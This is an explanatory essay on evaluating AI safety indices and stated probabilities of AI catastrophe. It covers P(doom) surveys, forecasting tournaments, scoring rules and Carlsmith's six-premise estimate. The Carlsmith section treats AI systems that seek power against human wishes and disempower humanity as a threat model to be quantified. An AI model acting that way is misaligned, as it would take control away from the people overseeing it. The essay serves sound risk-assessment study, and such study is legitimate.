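Builders of safety indices who have no principled weights can often use equal ones. An index may also apply the same information more consistently than an expert who weighs it differently each time. Formulas are better than people at adding up variables, but Dawes emphasised that people still have to choose the right variables and know which direction is better.

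Apgar and Dawes could check their scores against outcomes, such as whether the babies survived and how well the students did. Without that check, nobody could have distinguished the Apgar score from a score based on five equally sensible signs that predicted nothing. The OECD's ninth step is a weaker form of this check, comparing an index with other relevant measures.

Publishers of AI safety indices can test their scores against more common outcomes instead of waiting for a catastrophe. Artificial Analysis could compare its scores with how often independent testers, using methods outside the index, get dangerous help from each model. The Future of Life Institute could check whether companies with higher grades later had fewer serious incidents per user, or fixed problems faster.

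An outcome used to check a safety index has to be one on which every company can fail. Broken promises don't meet this requirement, because a company that never made a promise can't break one. The Future of Life Institute reports that the four highest-scoring companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, but this doesn't show that the index ranks companies backwards.

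### Doing Business and the incentive to climb

Governments and companies know how an index ranks them, and this can ruin an otherwise reasonable index. The World Bank's *Doing Business* is the clearest case. From 2003 the Bank published yearly data on how easy it was to start a company, get electricity, pay taxes and so on, and soon combined the data into a ranking that eventually covered 190 economies.

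The World Bank's Doing Business ranking strongly influenced governments. In 2012, Vladimir Putin set a target of moving Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and India's government aimed for the top 50. Thousands of reforms followed, and many of them probably made life easier for businesses. But the ranking was based on written rules and experts' answers about a standard imaginary company, usually in a country's largest city. A government could climb by fixing the procedures for that company without improving them for any others. When Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the official times for completing procedures with those real firms reported, they found almost no correlation.

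Changes in method also made the rankings misleading. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile for a fall in its Doing Business rank that came mainly from changes in what the Bank measured. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated the ranks with a constant method, and most of Chile's decline disappeared. Romer first suggested that politics might have played a part, then withdrew the suggestion, and soon left the Bank. Whether or not politics played a part, Chile's opposition had used the changes in rank against the government.

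WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had deliberately altered China's data for the 2018 edition. China was about to fall to 85th place, and senior officials wanted a better result while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more money. Staff considered changing the method, for example by adding Hong Kong's data to China's, but revised some of the inputs instead. China ranked 78th, the same as the year before. WilmerHale also found that staff had changed Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, denied putting pressure on anyone.

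The Bank cancelled *Doing Business* on the day it released the findings. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, gives separate scores for rules, public services and how well both work in practice, with no overall ranking. Governments no longer have a single number to influence, but they can still try to influence the separate scores.

AI indices have the same weak points, although there is no evidence that anyone has manipulated the ones described here. Artificial Analysis relied on industry partners to identify the harms of most concern, and some of those partners, such as Microsoft and AI21, make models themselves. The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tells each company how it could raise its future score "with relatively modest effort". This is a good way to encourage improvement if the indicators track safety closely, but otherwise companies will spend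 the effort on producing documents rather than improving safety.

An index can guard against this by grading companies' track records separately from their policies, as the institute does for whistleblowing. It found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said that Meta undermined the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An index that counted only whether a policy existed would have given Meta full credit.

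## Judging a stated probability of AI catastrophe

Many researchers and executives have stated a probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, often calling it their "P(doom)". A probability has a definite meaning, unlike a minute on IMD's clock, and a 10% chance is twice as large as a 5% chance whoever states it. But two people who both say 10% may have different events in mind, and both may have little evidence. A reader can ask six questions about any such number.

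1. Which event does it describe? Extinction is different from a permanent loss of control, and both are different from a disaster that kills a million people.
2. By when? A 5% risk by 2030 is far more alarming than a 5% risk over all time.
3. Conditional on what? The forecaster may be assuming that very capable AI arrives, or that governments do nothing.
4. Whose estimate is it, and how did that person come to be asked?
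5. By what method did they reach it?
6. What would change it?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) shows why a stated probability of doom needs a clearly defined event. It lists figures from well-known people, from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that these people define doom differently. Its figure for the safety researcher Paul Christiano is 46%, which he published in 2023 as his probability that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die within those ten years at 20%, so someone compiling a list could have picked any of the three numbers.

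Conditions get lost just as easily. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. In spring 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. A headline could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", but an even chance of something that is itself only 80% likely is 40%. (This is rough, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

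The event being forecast here is also a vote rather than the technology itself. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the same panel, first presented 23% as the chance of an outcome, when panellists had predicted how the panel would vote on it. The institute corrected the text after readers noticed.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument against basing policy on such probabilities in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a number alone isn't enough. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts privately. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within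 ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think officials should do the same when someone wants to restrict open releases of AI models because of a 10% chance of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to support a probability. One is induction from a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates how often something happens. A car insurer, for example, can use the accident records of similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

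A probability can also be deduced from a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use physics to extrapolate to the frequency of large ones and estimate how large an impact would wreck global agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI progress and politics. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain, but even if that were right, we couldn't deduce the probability of losing control from it.

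That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The phrase is harsh but fair when a forecaster gives only a number.

Plenty of data would not necessarily fix the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal took the statistical curve that death tolls follow in a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to the whole human population. The result was a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. titotal advised against taking this seriously, because the curve fits death tolls over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

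### Measuring skill at rare events

A forecaster who can't explain a probability might still point to a good track record. One measure of that record is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Scoring rules grade individual forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero or negative, and higher is better. For example, in 2022 FRI asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI reached that level in July 2025. Skilled generalist forecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%,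 and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 | 0.0074 | −0.09 |

Both forecasts scored badly, and the lower one scored worse. If no AI had won gold, the lower forecast would have scored better, but only slightly. Because an AI did win, a forecast of 0% would have received an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

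Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such scores can't identify forecasters who overestimate rare risks. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G each predict a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a true probability of one in a million. They estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

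The numbers are so large because F and G differ only on the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%, and only slightly on those. Averaged over all events, F's advantage per forecast is about 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and 0.00000033 on the Brier score, while luck changes a single score by about 0.3. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed is roughly (0.3 / advantage)². That is about 140 million forecasts for the logarithmic score and 800 billion for the Brier score.

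But this assumes that F and G forecast different events, so luck in two unrelated sets of outcomes hides the difference between them. In a forecasting tournament, people usually answer the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, and luck on those questions would not affect the comparison. About 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule, which is a thousandth of the original figure for the logarithmic score and a ten-millionth for the Brier score.

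Only about 1,000 of those 100,000 forecasts concern events with true probabilities below 1%. The rest contribute nothing to the test, so a tester could ask only about rare events. G would say 1% a thousand times, which implies about ten occurrences, but about five would happen. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

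So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimation of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". Such overestimation would still be hard to detect, since few tournaments ask hundreds of independent questions about very unlikely events. More importantly, someone could be excellent at judging the chances of dam failures and still be wrong about AI. They make this point separately, using the example of a forecaster who predicts elections well and then predicts an alien landing. This argument is better than the thought experiment and doesn't depend on the scoring rule.

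Their claim that scoring rules reward inflated estimates is weaker. They say an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of the plausible range because the logarithmic score penalizes a low forecast so severely when the event happens. But if someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the report with the best expected score is the mean, 5.05%, not 10%. The mean may look high to someone who thinks of 1% as the middle of that range, but it isn't inflated, because about 5% of the events would happen across many such cases.

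Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect selection bias among forecasters. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high P(doom) can signal commitment within the AI safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider possible underestimates, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Commenters at AI as Normal Technology objected that the same uncertainty applies to the essay's own assertion that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The objection is right, because that assertion is also a claim about a probability, and the essay gives no better evidence for it.

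### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor considered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) the most elaborate and best executed exercise of its kind. FRI ran it from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and the rest "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. They forecast first alone and then in teams, where experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another.

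The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for long-run questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what others will forecast. This works if the best way to predict others' forecasts is to work out the right answer yourself. If participants know last year's median forecast, they may copy it instead.

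The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but the experts disagreed even more among themselves. Their 75th-percentile forecast was 48 times their 25th-percentile forecast. The second decimal in 0.38% accurately describes the superforecasters' answers, but quoting it as an estimate of the risk would be false precision.

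Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when any embarrassing feedback is decades away. As this explanation would suggest, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Still, careful people can disagree about the same evidence because they started with different worldviews, and a follow-up study found that many of the disagreements went beyond AI.

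By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad, and experts had assigned 24.6%.

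Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if one had to trust either group on AI risk, it should be the forecasters, because past research found that such people outperform domain experts. These results weaken that argument, because the forecasters didn't outperform the experts in this tournament and did worse on AI progress. The experts' 3% could still be wrong, since someone can foresee that AI will get better at mathematics and yet misjudge whether it will kill everyone.

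FRI measured the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, and all were close to zero. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of a different group, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. The Epoch AI result counters the claim that worried people are simply ignorant about AI, but neither result shows which long-run probability to believe.

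### Surveys and panels from 2023 to 2026

The most cited survey figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main extinction question, chosen at random. The first asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second added "within the next 100 years". The median answer to both was 5%. The third asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI progress could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than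 all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly changed the median by at least a factor of two.

In October 2025 the survey's lead author, Katja Grace, answered critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little about the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that people who were already very worried about AI produced the headline number. The FAQ acknowledges that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates, but argues that they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey is good evidence against that claim, which is about researchers' opinions, but much weaker evidence about the risk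 itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

The format of a question can affect the answer far more than its wording does. FRI asked college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and their median was 2%. titotal recounts that in a follow-up, FRI first gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. AI Impacts replied that a researcher who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better. Both points are reasonable, but a belief that changes this much with the format can't be very definite.

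Newer surveys have mostly reached narrower groups.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential security | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| 89 people in a Harvard audience, before a talk | March 2026 | Extinction or similar, if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | 40–60% |
| The same 89 people, after the talk | March 2026 | The same | 60–80% |

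The summit figure comes from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, where commenters pointed out that people who consider the risk small rarely become AI safety leaders or attend such a summit. The figure reasonably summarizes what that community believes, but anyone who cites it in a proposal as "expert opinion" should specify which experts.

The Harvard numbers come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. The question used the 2023 survey's wording but told respondents to assume little outside interference, which describes a more dangerous world. The median rose one category, from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%, but 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only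 from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares discuss the self-selection, the added condition and possible social pressure. With so many differences in who was asked and how, a reader can't conclude that concern has grown tenfold since researchers gave a median of 5%.

A large sample doesn't guarantee a good response rate. According to AI Impacts, a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than the 2023 one but had a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. FRI's spring 2026 report on its panel gives no extinction probability. FRI asked how much AI will change society by 2040, and experts gave an 11% chance that the effect would be comparable to the rise of humans, which could be wonderful or terrible.

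### What vague words hide

The words that critics usually recommend in place of numerical probabilities can be misunderstood. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a landing by Cuban exiles would overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's writer meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

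Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor said they would call themselves optimists only if their number were about a thousand times smaller. They used her remark to show that people interpret probabilities very differently, but it also shows why stating a number is useful. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

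Molly Hickman, a co-author of the XPT paper who later worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities in policy in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that numbers make those claims clearer and make it easier to hold people to them. She also valued seeing how forecasts change over time. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users raised their probability of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing contradictory predictions.

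Hickman also used an invented example of two people who disagree about AI. One puts the risk of extinction at about one in a million and the other at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%. Stating these probabilities shows that the two also disagree about the near future, where they can check their predictions.

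They also reveal a mistake in the example. If the sceptic sees a 1% chance of an event that would justify a risk estimate of one in a thousand, then the estimate before the event must already be at least 1% of that, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's stated figure. The worrier's numbers are consistent, as long as the risk without an attack is about 9.2%. The mistake doesn't damage Hickman's argument. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had said that a "negligible" risk would become "small".

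### How much accuracy rounding destroys

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) provides the strongest evidence for precise subjective probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had used words instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. If rounding had made no difference, the extra detail would have been false precision.

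| Number of equal categories | Median loss, all forecasters | Median loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, like a scale of verbal phrases | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three, like low, medium and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two, like "we judge that" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look large partly because their original scores were so good. A 97% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 83.3%, the middle of the top third of the scale, raises the score to 0.028, about thirty times as high. Even so, the best forecasters clearly knew more than a few verbal categories could express. Training and practice were associated with more useful precision, while education and numeracy made little difference.

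Friedman and colleagues refute the claim that putting numbers on complicated political questions is always false precision. But they looked at forecasts made an average of 76 days before a question closed, and they say their data don't show whether this holds for forecasts many years ahead. People who forecast over a few months learn whether they were right and can improve, but nobody gets that feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

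The results are also mixed for low probabilities, where most estimates of AI catastrophe fall. For forecasts from 0% to 14%, rounding to seven categories reduced superforecasters' accuracy by a median of 32%. For forecasters as a whole, it improved the median score slightly under the Brier rule and by 7.5% under the logarithmic rule, because many of their extreme forecasts were overconfident. So whether the difference between 2% and 6% matters depends on who is forecasting and how accurate they have been on similar questions.

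These findings also apply to AI questions that resolve within months, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by next June. Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts too, if the milestone is meaningful. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity as performance on university-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Friedman and colleagues' study does not support distinguishing a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 12% chance.

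### When the difference between 1% and 10% matters

Seven equal categories would also put 1% and 10% together, which can hide an important difference. Suppose a government is considering a measure that would halve the probability of an AI catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the probability is 1%, the measure saves an expected $5 billion. If it is 10%, the measure saves an expected $50 billion. The measure is worth taking if it costs less than the expected saving.

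| Measure | Cost | Worth it if the probability is above | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | $1 billion | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| A six-month pause | $20 billion | 4% | No | Yes |
| A long ban | $100 billion | 20% | No | No |

A decision often depends only on which side of a threshold the probability is on. Here, the choice between 1% and 10% affects only whether to pause, so people arguing about inspections or the ban can accept either number. Even the eightfold gap between the XPT's medians wouldn't matter. If 0.38% and 3% were the two groups' estimates for this catastrophe, both would support inspections and reject the pause.

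The threshold depends on other guesses, though. If the pause reduced the probability by a twentieth instead of a half, it would be worthwhile only above 40%, so estimates of 1% and 10% would lead to the same decision. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that you can't tell from P(doom) alone how much a policy would change it. Forecasters rarely say what precautions they assume, so readers often can't tell whether the number already includes a measure's effect.

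Researchers can ask people to compare the risk with a threshold instead of stating a probability. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, describes its survey of 111 national security professionals. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% considered an AI-induced catastrophe at least as likely as the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This connects belief to a decision more directly than a P(doom) does. But one respondent might have a threshold of 0.1% and another 20%, so people who gave the same answer could still disagree widely about both the risk and how much of it to accept.

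For extinction, the size of the loss can make the probability almost irrelevant. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a pause that cost $20 billion and halved the risk would be worthwhile at any probability above one in two million. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely God's existence is. Under this calculation, lowering the estimate from 10% to 1% would not weaken the case for a pause. It is more useful to question the value placed on the loss and the claim that a pause would halve the risk.

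## Checking estimates built from many steps

A bare statement that the risk is 10% gives a reader nothing to check. One remedy is to list the things that would have to happen first and give each a probability. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule for combining them is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The word "given" matters because one step can change the probability of the next. Suppose a traveller's first plane leaves late 30% of the time, and she misses her connection 20% of the time overall. If she misses it half the time after a late departure, the chance of both is 15%. Multiplying 30% by 20% gives only 6%, because it ignores that a late departure makes a missed connection much more likely.

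People split a risk into steps because single steps are often easier to judge than the whole, and different experts can judge different steps. Splitting it can also show where two people disagree.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will seek power against our wishes and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split this outcome into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities, and the last column gives their median estimates.

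| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
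| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%, but these totals don't show where they disagreed. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three, so their lower total did not come from doubt that powerful AI would arrive. Someone trying to change their minds would do better to discuss whether people could contain a misbehaving system than how fast AI is improving.

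(Multiplying the superforecasters' column gives 0.2%, a fifth of their actual overall estimate. The median of a product usually differs from the product of the medians, so a reader shouldn't multiply a column of medians and expect to get the group's view.)

Carlsmith also collected the answers of twelve other reviewers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace put only a 10% chance on the first premise and thought that large failures would be very likely if the first three premises held. The engineer put 90% on the first premise and only 10% on large failures. If both learned that the technology would definitely arrive, and changed nothing else,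 Wallace's answers would imply a 17% risk and the engineer's 2.5%. Although their totals match, the two reviewers disagree widely about what to do if AI progresses quickly.

A small change to every step changes the total a lot. Here is the product of six equal probabilities, one for each step.

| Each step | Product of six |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 53% |

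Few people could explain why a step about future politics deserves 0.7 rather than 0.6 or 0.8, yet using 0.8 instead of 0.6 for all six steps raises the answer from 5% to 26%. Carlsmith was open about this uncertainty. His low-end and high-end guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Adding a decimal place to his 5% estimate would certainly be false precision.

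In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gave no new probabilities for the premises. Doubling the alignment premise from 40% to 80% would be enough to produce that increase. So would adding between 6 and 12 points to every premise except the last. These changes would have quite different implications, since only the first is a big change of mind about a single premise. A reader who sees only "more than 10%" can't tell whether Carlsmith made either change, and so loses much of the benefit of having six premises.

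### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

Yudkowsky described three ways an estimate built from many steps can come out too low. People may multiply probabilities that aren't properly conditional on the earlier steps. They may forget other routes to the outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

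An invented example shows how much the conditioning can matter. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Overall, each step has a 50% chance, so someone who treats the steps as independent gets 12.5%. The right answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, which is 36.5%. The correct conditional probabilities rise from 50% to 82% to 89%, because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless.

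If Silver made a mistake, it was of this kind. In *Multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, when Trump's success surprised many people. He thought it much less reasonable to say that if Trump had already passed four stages, he would still have at most a 50% chance of passing each of the other two.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares raised a similar worry, that the number of steps had produced Carlsmith's estimate. He argued that someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will drift towards a total of 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

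Judging by Soares's own numbers, this effect appears to be real but fairly small. He estimated the risk at 77% with a three-step version of the argument, then at 69% with the six-step version. Adding three steps therefore lowered his estimate by 8 points, while he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart on either version. Most of that gap comes from what they believe about the steps. Carlsmith also got about 5% from the three-step version (65% × 35% × 20%), although he admitted that he was by then too used to the six premises for this to be much of a check.

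The objection about alternative routes is correct, but reviewers can disagree about how large a correction it requires. Carlsmith accepted that his product is a lower bound, because somebody might, for example, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, evidently wanted a bigger correction. His six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

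Defenders of the method reply that a person who skips the steps can make all the same mistakes without anyone noticing. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional, as a footnote explained, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe after several surprising steps had come true. But he pointed out that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works much better there than guessing the total.

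The method works best in cases like Kaufman's example, where a business has records for each step and soon finds out whether the combined estimate was right. Nobody has such records or feedback for the loss of control over AI. Still, Carlsmith is right that guessing the final probability directly doesn't solve this, since an argument with only one or two premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. Soares could criticise how Carlsmith handled the steps only because Carlsmith had written them down.

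Lists of alternatives can cause the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. If each really has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. An author can push an estimate toward the number they want by adding routes to raise it or steps to lower it.

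A good check is therefore to write out the steps to the opposite outcome as well. In Soares's illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take it seriously and competently (60%). The product is a 22.5% chance of survival, compared with the 95% that Carlsmith's premises imply. The individual probabilities are about equally moderate in both lists, but Soares's list makes survival depend on every step, while Carlsmith's makes catastrophe depend on every step. Carlsmith replied that we might well survive without one of Soares's three conditions, in which case 22.5% is too low. He also noted that some events really do require every condition to hold, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Which list is closer to the truth depends on whether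 its steps are really necessary, which a reader can ask about each one.

### Averaging uncertain probabilities

Someone may also be unsure what probability to give a single step. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1. The ordinary mean is about 0.05 and the geometric mean is 0.01.

The ordinary mean is the right estimate of the step's probability, because about 5% of such steps would happen in the long run. The geometric mean is about five times too low, and the error compounds across steps. For three independent steps like this one, multiplying the ordinary means gives a chance of 1 in 7,800, while multiplying the geometric means gives 1 in a million.

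One proper use of the geometric mean is to combine several forecasters' estimates of the same probability. Jaime Sevilla, who studies forecasting, recommends taking the geometric mean of the odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In two large comparisons he cites, this was more accurate than the ordinary mean of the probabilities. But he recommends the ordinary mean for combining models whose assumptions exclude one another, since at most one of them can be right.

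### The Drake equation

In some problems an average of any kind is the wrong thing to calculate. The Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961, estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect:

N = R × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f꜀ × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fₚ is the share with planets, and nₑ is the number of habitable planets for each of those stars. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, and the share of those that send out signals. L is how many years the signals last. Scientists have often put in one best guess for each factor and gotten a large N. Yet we see no sign of anyone, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

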